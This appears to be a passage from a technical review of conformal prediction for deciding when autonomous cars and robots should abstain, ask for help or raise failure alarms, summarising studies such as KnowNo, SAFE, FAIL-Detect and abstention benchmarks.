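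Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, set a stricter target, α = 0.10, for detecting railway signals in 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines. For signals the detectors found, the enlarged boxes contained the whole signal in 92% to 100% of cases, and their sides grew by 33% to 96%. The YOLOv5m detector needed the smallest enlargement, although it was the least accurate of the three tested. It reported few signals but placed their boxes precisely, and the guarantee does not cover the signals it missed.

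When Andéol and colleagues also counted missed signals, two of the three detectors could not meet the target without further training. Enlarging boxes can't help in an image where the detector has drawn none. After training on railway images, YOLOv5m could meet the target, but under the strictest criterion each side of its boxes had to be made 23 to 26 times as long, which made the boxes useless for locating a signal.

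Both studies evaluated the accuracy of the detectors and the coverage and size of the enlarged boxes, but neither tested an abstention rule. The enlarged boxes would be a poor basis for abstaining because the methods add a fixed number of pixels or a fixed percentage of the box's size, so the margin is the same in fog as in sunshine. An abstention rule needs a measure of uncertainty that changes with the image.

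### Tests on driving images

The confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object more directly affects what a car misses. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated this threshold with conformal risk control so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image on average. Their preliminary results come from real road images, including 889 from the DAWN dataset that show fog, rain, snow or blowing sand.

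With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every group and made 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. In BDD100K, the driving dataset from Wang and Dobriban's experiment, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, so a planner that responded to all of them might brake almost constantly.

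Taylor and colleagues instead propose letting the user set λ, the number of false detections worth accepting to avoid one missed object. The system then keeps a detection if its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% when λ = 10. This applies the logic of Chow's rule to individual detections. It requires accurate probabilities, but the estimates were inaccurate in fog. About 17% of the detections with estimated probabilities near 9.1% were real objects, so the system would discard some detections that the user's setting called for keeping.

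Using separate thresholds also requires knowing the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognize it from the camera alone but could not reliably identify fog, the condition in which the single threshold failed.

Earlier tests on driving data, which Taylor and colleagues review, leave similar gaps. Doula and colleagues built conformal sets of possible classes for road users and replaced large sets with a broader category, such as "vehicle" for "van or truck". This reduced the average set from 6.16 members to one while keeping coverage at 90%. But the coverage figure pools all driving conditions and includes only road users that the detector found. Oksuz and colleagues built a detector that can reject a whole image, though without a conformal guarantee. When they trained it on one driving dataset and tested it on another, it missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections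 were false.

Taylor and colleagues' system only chooses which detections to keep and has no rule for declining a whole scene. Such a rule could not rely on detection scores alone, because between 11% and 18% of the objects in their tests produced no detection, and therefore no score, even at the lowest threshold. The decision to slow down for them would have to be based on other information, such as data from another sensor or a direct measurement of visibility.

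## When should a robot that plans in language ask a person for help?

A person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A better camera would not show which bowl the person meant, and heating the metal one could start a fire. Unlike a car in traffic, the robot can stop and wait, so asking the person is practical. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use conformal prediction to determine when such a robot should ask. In their method, KnowNo, a large language model plans the robot's next step.

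### Planning as a multiple-choice question

A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole plan, but this is a poor confidence score because long sentences tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, and the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same action. KnowNo avoids both problems by turning the choice of the next step into a multiple-choice question.

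1. The model receives a text description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four different possible next steps, labeled A to D.
2. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model picks the correct option, and the program records the probability it gives to each of the five letters.
4. The prediction set keeps every option whose probability is at least the conformal threshold τ.
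5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the set.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50, the metal bowl 0.38 and each of the other three options 0.04. With τ = 0.20 the set contains both bowls, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

Without option E, no prediction set could contain a correct label when all four proposed steps are wrong. If E is the right option, the person tells the robot what to do instead. The robot must also ask for help when the set contains only E, because that single option gives it nothing to carry out.

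Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios labeled with the correct option. Labeling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they also lowered the miscoverage level until the target held with 99% probability over random draws of the set. With 400 scenarios, this means calibrating for a miss rate of about 11% to guarantee at most 15%.

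### One threshold for a whole task

Sorting three objects takes several decisions, and each one changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Errors also accumulate. A robot with a 75% chance of being right at each of three independent steps completes only 42% of its tasks. An engineer could divide a 25% error allowance among the steps, permitting about 8% at each, but Ren and colleagues consider bounds of this kind too conservative.

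KnowNo instead treats each whole task as a single calibration example. The confidence for a task is the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct option at any step:

confidence = min p(correct option at step t) over all steps t

If the correct options in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.60, the task's confidence is the lowest of these, 0.25. Separate tasks are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not, so ordinary split conformal prediction gives a threshold τ such that a new task's confidence is at least τ with probability at least 1 − α.

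This threshold defines a set of whole sequences, but the robot has to act at the first step, before it has seen the later ones. It can apply the threshold one step at a time, keeping every option with a probability of at least τ, because the lowest probability in a sequence is at least τ exactly when all of them are. The correct sequence is therefore in the set of sequences exactly when the correct option is in the set at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In the example, τ = 0.20 keeps the correct option at all three steps, while τ = 0.30 excludes it at the second.

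The calibration sequences come from tasks in which every earlier action was correct, so a robot that makes a mistake may see scenes unlike any of them. The proof doesn't need to cover those scenes, because the whole task already counts as a failure once a set omits the correct option. As long as each set contains the correct option, the robot takes the correct action, with help if necessary, and the task continues as it would have during calibration.

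A guarantee for the whole task makes the robot ask more often. Longer tasks have more steps at which the correct option might get a low probability, so the threshold τ has to be lower at every step, including the easy ones.

Several options may be acceptable, as when the person wants a soda and either of two would do. Calibration then uses the acceptable option with the highest probability, and the guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable option. In a task with several steps, the person must also choose the highest-ranked acceptable option at each step, because the proof covers only that sequence of choices. The robot therefore lists the options in order of confidence.

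### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, a method that adds options from most to least likely until their total probability exceeds the target success rate. Simple Set relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls, following instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. The target success rate was 85%, and each method had 200 trials per type of vagueness. KnowNo came closest to the target overall, and in the most ambiguous setting it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

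The next tests used two physical robots, both using the language model PaLM-2L. One was an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in its instructions. The other was a mobile robot in an office kitchen that had to put objects away or throw them out. The target was 75% for the arm and 85% for the kitchen robot.

| | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help | Trials with help |
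|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting arm, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting arm, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen robot, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

The shares of correct plans match because Ren and colleagues first adjusted Simple Set in simulation until it planned as well as KnowNo. The comparison therefore shows how much help each method needed for the same quality of plan. With the nominal 75% target for the sorting arm, Simple Set asked for help at 87% of the steps.

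The sorting results come from 50 trials per method, so KnowNo ran only four more trials without help than Simple Set did. The 14-percentage-point difference in the share of steps with help is better evidence that KnowNo asks for help less often. In the kitchen, KnowNo met its target for plans but not for completed tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios with GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. The model favored options D and E over A and B, which made its probabilities less useful. Conformal calibration compensated for the weaker planner by making KnowNo ask for help more often. It asked in 86% of cases and produced correct plans in 87%.

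### The robot and its helper share the guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee covers the robot and the person together. They could meet the target even if the robot's probabilities were random, because the person would then supply nearly all the answers. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of what the robot can do alone.

The sorting arm ran about four of its 50 trials without help. The upper limit on selective risk given earlier, α divided by the acting rate, exceeds 100% here, so all four could have failed without violating the guarantee. For the kitchen robot, which acted alone in 33% of trials, the limit is about 45%. The main results combine the trials with and without help, so they don't show how often the robots were right when they didn't ask for help.

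The guarantee also assumes that the person always gives the right answer when the set contains it. Suppose the sorting arm makes three decisions per task and asks about 58% of them, as in the experiment. If the person gets 5% of the answers wrong, task success could fall by up to 9 percentage points. Tired or distracted people make such mistakes, and the arm asks for help in 92% of its trials.

Ren and colleagues also assume that the text description includes the relevant objects and that the robot can carry out the steps the planner proposes. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the language model may be confident about the plastic one only because the description omits the metal one. Calibration could account for such errors if the calibration scenarios used the same detector, but the guarantee would not extend to a kitchen where the detector does worse.

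### Fewer needless questions

A robot can ask for help too often and still act wrongly when it doesn't ask. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measures these two problems separately. The over-ask rate is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway. The over-step rate, or selective risk, is the robot's error rate when it doesn't ask.

The method gives the language model examples of how to reason about an unclear instruction. A language model first sees 400 tasks with the valid options marked and explains why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The planner then writes its own explanation before it chooses. The conformal version takes the probabilities of the option letters after this explanation and calibrates them as KnowNo does. In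 the direct version, the model writes out which options it considers valid, with no guarantee.

Liang and colleagues tested both versions and KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, some of which involved hazards such as metal in a microwave. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains what the person wanted | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
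| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-step rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set matches the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions and was still wrong in about a third of the cases in which it didn't ask. The explanations removed most of the needless questions but barely changed the number of errors the robot made without help. KnowNo acted alone on 45 of the 200 tasks and introspective planning on 74, and each made about 16 such errors. The over-step rate fell because the robot acted alone more often.

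The exact-match figures measure the quality of the robot's questions. If a person asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the trial counts as a success because the robot has asked for help and its set may well contain the right answer, but the person has to read an option that makes no sense. A higher coverage target tends to add more such options.

The direct version did better than the conformal one on every measure except the help rate. The conformal version asked slightly less often and was wrong far more often when it acted alone, although Liang and colleagues describe conformal prediction as the more conservative choice. The letter probabilities were apparently a poorer guide to ambiguity than the options the model wrote out. Part of the difference comes from the 85% target, which allows the conformal sets to miss what the person wanted in 15% of cases. However,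 the direct version has no threshold that a user could change if a 96.5% success rate were too low, for example in a kitchen with metal bowls.

### Telling ambiguity from inability

A question helps only if the person's answer removes the difficulty. If the robot cannot fit a peg into a hole, asking which hole the person prefers will not help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, criticize earlier methods for assuming that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Those methods include KnowNo and a 2024 method by Lidard and colleagues, which uses conformal prediction to form sets of a person's possible intentions.

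Their own method starts from movements that the robot might actually make. A learned controller proposes ten, and a second network predicts the camera images that would follow from each. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole." Another model then compares the instruction with these descriptions and a final option, "none of the above". The conformal set determines what happens next:

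- If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If the set has more than one member, the robot asks the person what they meant, rewrites the instruction and checks again.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes the controls and corrects the movement, and the robot later learns from the correction.

Yuan and colleagues also changed KnowNo's score. When an instruction has several correct options, KnowNo calibrates on the most probable one, so the set may contain only that option, and the robot then proceeds without asking. Yuan and colleagues calibrate on the least probable correct option, so that the set contains all the correct options with probability at least 1 − α. If an instruction has two possible meanings and the set contains both, the robot has to ask.

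The model's probabilities also needed work before calibration. Suppose a person asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. A model that compares the instruction directly with the descriptions tends to be very confident in the right-hand hole, since every description mentions it. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list the possible intentions, estimate how likely each is, and then judge the options separately for each intention:

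p(option) = sum over intentions of p(option given the intention) × p(intention)

If the model gives a probability of 0.10 to the person being left-handed, it now gives about the same probability to "none of the above", because no proposed movement would suit a left-handed person. If the threshold is below 0.10, that option enters the prediction set and the robot asks for help.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 scene-instruction pairs, with a target of 85%, and tested on 40. One task for their physical arm was to put a cup in one of two bins. The breakdown of results in their appendix corresponds to the following counts for the 20 ambiguous instructions.

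| | Uncalibrated model | With calibration and questions | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Justified request for help | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong action | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Needless request for help | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration and questions reduced wrong actions from eight to two. Calibration made little difference on clear instructions (17 correct actions in 20, compared with 16), since there was less to ask about. In the harder task of inserting a block into a hole, correct actions on ambiguous instructions rose from 40% to 55%.

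Further training on the human corrections again raised the number of completed tasks, but it also raised the number of wrong actions from two to four. The robot no longer made any justified requests for help, perhaps because it had learned a plausible movement for every instruction. With only 20 trials, the two extra errors could be chance, but they are still a reason to count wrong actions separately from successes whenever a robot learns from its own abstentions.

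The method also needs less human effort than two older methods that collect corrections. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of the robot's steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its controller disagreed. These figures count a spoken question as a single step, which seems reasonable if answering is much easier than steering an arm.

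Yuan and colleagues assume that the robot's predictions of each movement's outcome are correct and correctly described, instead of assuming that the robot can execute any plan. They drew their test and calibration instructions from the same list, so the results don't show how the method would handle a person who words instructions differently.

### Models that decide for themselves when to decline

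Without calibration, a robot depends on its model to recognize a bad question or instruction. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions that they would ask a robot. They found that 32.4% of the questions lacked information the robot would need to answer them. They used this work to build AbstainEQA, a benchmark with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline and the same number that it can answer. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about "the white cabinet" in a room with several, and others ask about an object that isn't there or about a matter of taste.

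| | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined when several objects fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 4.4% |
| People | 91.2% | 88.6% |

The models almost never declined in the situation with the two bowls (right-hand column). They did much better when the information was plainly missing, for example when a question asked for the area of a room. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 86% of such questions. Unanswerable questions also affected movement. A robot that searched for the answer reached its target in 77% of cases when the question was clear and 61% when it wasn't.

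In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior when models had to plan actions. Their benchmark pairs 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined most often, at 39.0%, and Qwen 3.5 27B least often, at 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, declined 16.5% of the time. Across all six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the named object was missing from the scene and only 2.6% when several objects matched the description.

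Yeke and colleagues sorted the failures of one of the models, GPT 5.4. In the largest group, 964 cases, it simply picked one of the possible objects. In another 430, it invented an object that the image didn't show. GPT 5.4 also declined less often with more reasoning effort. Wu and colleagues saw the same with the largest Qwen3-VL model they tested, whose abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 31.3% to 21.7% when it reasoned at length. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more deliberation helps a model construct a plausible plan or a workaround.

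Some of these failures are easier to defend than inventing objects. If a person asks for a wooden block and any of three would do, picking one is helpful, and KnowNo's rule for several acceptable options would count it as correct. A mobile robot might also sensibly go and look for an object that isn't in view. The benchmark counts both as failures to abstain.

### Can a prompt replace calibration?

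Yeke and colleagues also tried to correct the behavior on 1,000 of the tasks using only instructions. One prompt specified when the model should abstain, another gave an example for each of the benchmark's eight categories, and a third did both.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | GPT 5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Explicit policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
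| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

A few lines of prompt text produced these large gains, but every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The table doesn't measure how many good instructions the prompted models would also have declined.

AbstainEQA includes answerable questions, and the same kind of remedy looked much worse there. A prompt that encouraged Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 28.6% to 75.9%. The reported precision implies that the share of answerable questions it declined also rose, from about 9% to 58%. If 32.4% of people's questions are unanswerable, as in the survey, the prompted model would decline about 635 of every 1,000 questions, and about 390 of those would be answerable. With a more detailed prompt, a robot that explored before answering declined nearly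 every question, answerable or not.

The prompt made the model more willing to abstain but not much better at recognizing when it should. Conformal calibration can't correct poor scores either. If a model gives one of two identical cabinets a probability of 0.97, τ has to be very low for the other to enter the set, and at that threshold the robot will also ask about many clear instructions. But calibration adds a labeled sample that includes clear instructions, so the engineer can see the false alarms before deploying the robot.

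Training can make the scores look better than they are. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their questions, and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones rose from 27% to 83%, with few false alarms. The results hardly changed when they replaced the real images with random ones. The model had learned that certain words, such as "who", tend to occur in unanswerable questions. A conformal threshold fitted to these scores would pass any test with similarly worded questions, even though the same question about a white cabinet can be clear in one room and ambiguous in another.

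## When should a learned robot policy stop in the middle of a task?

KnowNo's robot can ask before it acts because its planner chooses among a few named steps. A vision-language-action model has no such list. It is a neural network that repeatedly converts camera images and a written instruction into motor commands until the task ends. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) points out that these models tend to fail gradually, through drift, misalignment or small errors that build up, rather than through one wrong choice. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that they succeed on 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training, but only 30–60% at new ones.

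A monitor for a learned robot policy computes a failure score at every step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The robot then stops, backs up or calls a person. Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the threshold in two different ways.

### Which error should the threshold limit?

The invented table below sorts 1,000 runs of a robot by the highest failure score each one reached.

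| Highest score in the run | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 480 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 280 | 90 |
| Above 0.7 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

If the engineer calibrates on successful runs and allows 5% false alarms, the threshold is 0.7. The monitor then interrupts 40 of the 800 successful runs and misses 100 of the 200 failures. The guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures. A monitor that stopped a random 5% of runs would meet the same guarantee and miss 95% of the failures.

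If the engineer calibrates on failed runs and allows the monitor to miss 5% of failures, the threshold is 0.4. The monitor now misses only 10 failures, but it interrupts 320 successful runs, or 40% of them.

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 catches 90 more failures and adds 280 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed failure is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. This is likely for a robot carrying boiling water and less likely for one folding towels. Reducing missed failures and false alarms at the same time requires a better score.

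Most monitors for robot arms are calibrated on successful runs, because failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and the next failure may not resemble any recorded one.

### One guarantee for a whole run

A monitor that checks the score at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a successful run had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The remedy is to treat each whole run as a single calibration example, as KnowNo does for tasks with several steps.

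The simplest version takes the highest score in each successful calibration run and computes the conformal threshold from those. But scores often change in a regular way during a run. A constant threshold that is high enough for the most uncertain moment, such as the instant before a grasp, is too lenient at other times. A functional conformal band sets a separate threshold for each time t:

upper(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

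Here μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h(t) is a margin. An engineer can build this band in three steps.

1. Use some of the successful runs to compute the average score and its typical spread at each time.
2. For each remaining successful run, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds the average at any time, measured in spreads.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from these largest excesses, and multiply it by the spread at each time to get h(t).

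Suppose the threshold in step 3 is 2.5 spreads. Two seconds into the task, the average score is 0.10 and the spread is 0.02, so the limit is 0.15. At ten seconds, the average is 0.40 and the spread is 0.10, so the limit is 0.65. A score of 0.30 therefore triggers an alarm at two seconds but not at ten. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its score stays within the limit from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α, so the false alarm rate is at most α.

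The probability that an alarm is right can be well below 1 − α. At the threshold of 0.7 in the table, α is 5%, but only 100 of the 140 runs that trigger an alarm are failures (71%). Gu and colleagues are therefore not justified in adding that a run whose score leaves the band can be declared a failure with a nominal confidence of 1 − α.

### SAFE on familiar and new tasks

Gu and colleagues' monitor, SAFE, reads the numbers in the policy's last layer before the policy turns them into commands. When one policy, π0-FAST, failed in simulation, these numbers tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. In one run, they started outside that region and moved into it when the robot dropped a pot.

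A small network turns these numbers into a failure score. One version, SAFE-MLP, gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values as the run proceeds. Its score can only rise, which is a good reason to use a threshold that changes over time. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single value between 0 and 1. Both learn from successful and failed runs of several tasks, and the only label they require is how each run ended.

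The main tests used AUROC to measure how well the highest score in each run separates failed runs from successful ones. One of the simulators, LIBERO, ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue until the time limit. A monitor that only tracked elapsed time would have looked perfect, so Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task over the same length of time.

On simulated tasks held out from training, SAFE-MLP had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.739 for the best baseline. It led on two of the four combinations of policy and simulator, while methods that sample ten possible actions at each step did slightly better on the other two. This sampling made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond per step.

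The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. SAFE-MLP's AUROC was 0.87 on the tasks it had trained on. On new tasks it was 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the best baseline. They suspect that failures in such varied tasks have little in common.

The conformal guarantee is also doubtful on new tasks. SAFE calibrates its band on successful runs of familiar tasks, and runs of a new task need not be exchangeable with them. The false alarm rate stayed close to α in two of the five test settings and was higher in the other three. Gu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and keep the band as a systematic way to choose a threshold.

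To judge the timing, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked the moment when they would have taken over. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm earlier. With π0-FAST in LIBERO at α = 0.15, it had already flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. An alarm that early can hardly be a response to anything the robot has done, so it amounts to declining the task at the outset. Some other robots seemed to be on track until time ran out, and Gu and colleagues think those failures would be hard for any monitor to detect.

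### Monitors that need no examples of failure

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a method that combines a learned score with a time-varying conformal band and uses only successful runs for training and calibration. The best of the scores tested, logpZO, measures how unusual the current situation is compared with those runs.

This works to the extent that unusual situations lead to failure. Gu and colleagues object that a policy meant for new tasks will meet many unusual situations that it can handle. They adapted logpZO to learn from failures as well, and its AUROC on new tasks was 0.71 in simulation and 0.52 on the real arm (guessing gives 0.50). But the ranking of logpZO and SAFE is not settled. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained both on only three simulated tasks, and with π0-FAST, logpZO reached 0.81 on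 new tasks, compared with 0.73 for the better version of SAFE.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) also uses no failure data but monitors two signals. One is the distance between the policy's last-layer activations and those from its training data. The other is disagreement between successive predictions. A policy typically predicts a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts a new sequence, so the two sequences overlap. If the first puts the gripper 30 cm to the left at a given moment and the second puts it 42 cm to the left at the same moment, the policy has changed its plan. The monitor divides the disagreement by the robot's speed, because the same disagreement matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the result over time so that a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm.

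VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either of its two signals exceeds its own conformal threshold. If each threshold allows a 5% false alarm rate, the two together can produce a rate of up to 10%. The thresholds stay constant over time because some tasks vary greatly in length, so a threshold that changed with elapsed time would compare runs at different stages of the task.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks with two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, using about 80 runs per policy and task. They measured delay as the fraction of the run that had passed when the alarm came, counted a missed failure as 1, and combined the results over many thresholds. The scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.08 to 0.28 with X-VLA and from 0.10 to 0.49 with π0.5.

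STAC, a rival method that samples many plans at each step, separated failures from successes almost perfectly on simulated tasks with X-VLA. VLA-FAIL was slightly less accurate but detected failures sooner, with a delay score of 0.18 compared with STAC's 0.31. VLA-FAIL could therefore be the better monitor for a robot that has to stop before it drops something.

VLA-FAIL can fail to flag a robot that is confidently wrong, such as one that ignores part of its instruction while moving smoothly through a familiar scene. Seligmann and colleagues say that the method offers no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

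### Calibrating on dangerous situations

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, limit missed failures instead. Their main example is a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. A model predicts where everyone will be, and the predicted distance serves as a safety score. Because the forecast may be poor, the system must estimate how large the predicted distance can be in situations that turn out to be dangerous.

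Luo and colleagues therefore calibrate only on situations that did turn out to be dangerous. For a new situation, they compute

q = (number of dangerous examples with a lower predicted distance + 1) / (number of dangerous examples + 1)

and issue a warning if q is at most 1 − ε. (The full method breaks ties at random.) With M dangerous examples, the probability of missing a new dangerous situation is at most ε + 1/(M + 1).

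Suppose the target is to miss at most 5% of dangerous situations, and the engineer has 29 dangerous examples. Then ε is 0.05 − 1/30, or about 0.017, and the system gives no warning only if the new predicted distance is larger than all 29 recorded ones. If the new situation is dangerous and exchangeable with the examples, the chance of a miss is 1 in 30, or 3.3%, by the usual counting argument.

This limit holds however inaccurate the forecasting model is. An inaccurate model predicts a large distance in some dangerous situations, which raises the threshold and causes more false alarms.

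Having too few dangerous examples also leads to frequent false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the order of the scores, has T dangerous examples, and must keep its miss rate below ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine examples and a 5% limit on misses, it would issue warnings in at least half of all safe situations.

The 3.3% miss rate is an average over possible sets of 29 examples, and about 23% of such sets would give a threshold with a long-run miss rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues compare their method with a standard bound that holds with high confidence but needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², which is about 600 for a 5% limit and 95% confidence. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because by the calculation used earlier for selective risk, 59 dangerous examples are enough if a threshold fixed beforehand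 misses none of them.

Tests of the warning system used two collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and a set from Lyft, mostly with about 50 dangerous examples for calibration. The miss rate stayed within its limit, and the false alarm rate was below 1% in many of the settings. The miss rate also stayed within the limit, with few false alarms, in a robotic grasping test where the system had to predict when the robot would fail to pick up an object. In the driving tests, "dangerous" meant that another road user came within a set distance, adjusted for the direction of travel, so the results concern close approaches rather than crashes.

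The guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately, so misses may still cluster. Clustering matters little to a driver who faces one such situation in years, but it matters to the operator of a large fleet, because many of its cars could miss the same hazard on the same day. Luo and colleagues found little clustering in the two driving datasets.

### Learning when a failure begins

SAFE is trained with every step of a failed run labeled as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped a cup at the end. Several later monitors use labels that mark when the run started to go wrong.

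Karli and colleagues compared both kinds of label. Their monitor feeds the probabilities that π0-FAST assigns to its movement tokens into a small network, which determines at each step whether the robot should request help. They trained one version on expert labels for every step and the other only on how each run ended. They also tested a conformal threshold on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are.

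| | Conformal entropy threshold | Step labels | Outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a request, failed runs | 11.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% |
| Steps with a request, successful runs | 3.1% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| Requests per successful run | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Time to first request, failed runs | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

The times appear to be in steps, with about 15 steps per run. The robot asked for help earliest with step labels, but it also interrupted successful runs most often. With outcome labels, it asked late and rarely interrupted a run unnecessarily. The large gap in the first row matters less than it seems, because one request is enough if it comes in time.

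Ma and colleagues reduce the work of labeling steps. FailureSpot first trains on signs of trouble in the robot's commands, such as commands that make it freeze or swing about. People then mark the start of the failure in only the most uncertain runs, 15% of those available from the training tasks. The threshold is a conformal band like SAFE's. In simulation with the policy π0, FailureSpot's AUROC for whole runs of new tasks was 0.82, compared with 0.68 for SAFE. With π0-FAST it narrowly beat logpZO, and with OpenVLA it was close to guessing. At its most accurate setting, its average alarm came before the average start of failure, but this comparison doesn't show how many individual alarms came too late.

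*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm as a success only if it comes by the time the failure starts. Training leaves out the part of each failed run after the failure starts, because the paper's monitor, VLA-TuG, is meant to recognize a robot that is about to fail. The AI model Gemini marked the failure times from video. The table gives the share of failures caught in time on new tasks, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

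| What was new | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks, simulated | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| Combinations of familiar elements, simulated | 47% | 41% | 46% |
| A whole skill, simulated | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| A task on a real robot | 26% | 25% | 20% |

VLA-TuG's advantage was clearest when the skill itself was new, but the low scores matter more than the differences between monitors. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score roughly 20%, so on new tasks with a real robot, none of the three monitors did much better than chance at warning in time.

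Podolinsky and colleagues also retested FailureSpot, and it did worse on new tasks than the better version of SAFE in all five simulated settings. They describe FailureSpot as comparing predicted and executed movements, but Ma and colleagues' detector uses the policy's internal numbers, so Podolinsky and colleagues may have tested a different method.

### Limiting false alarms and late alarms together

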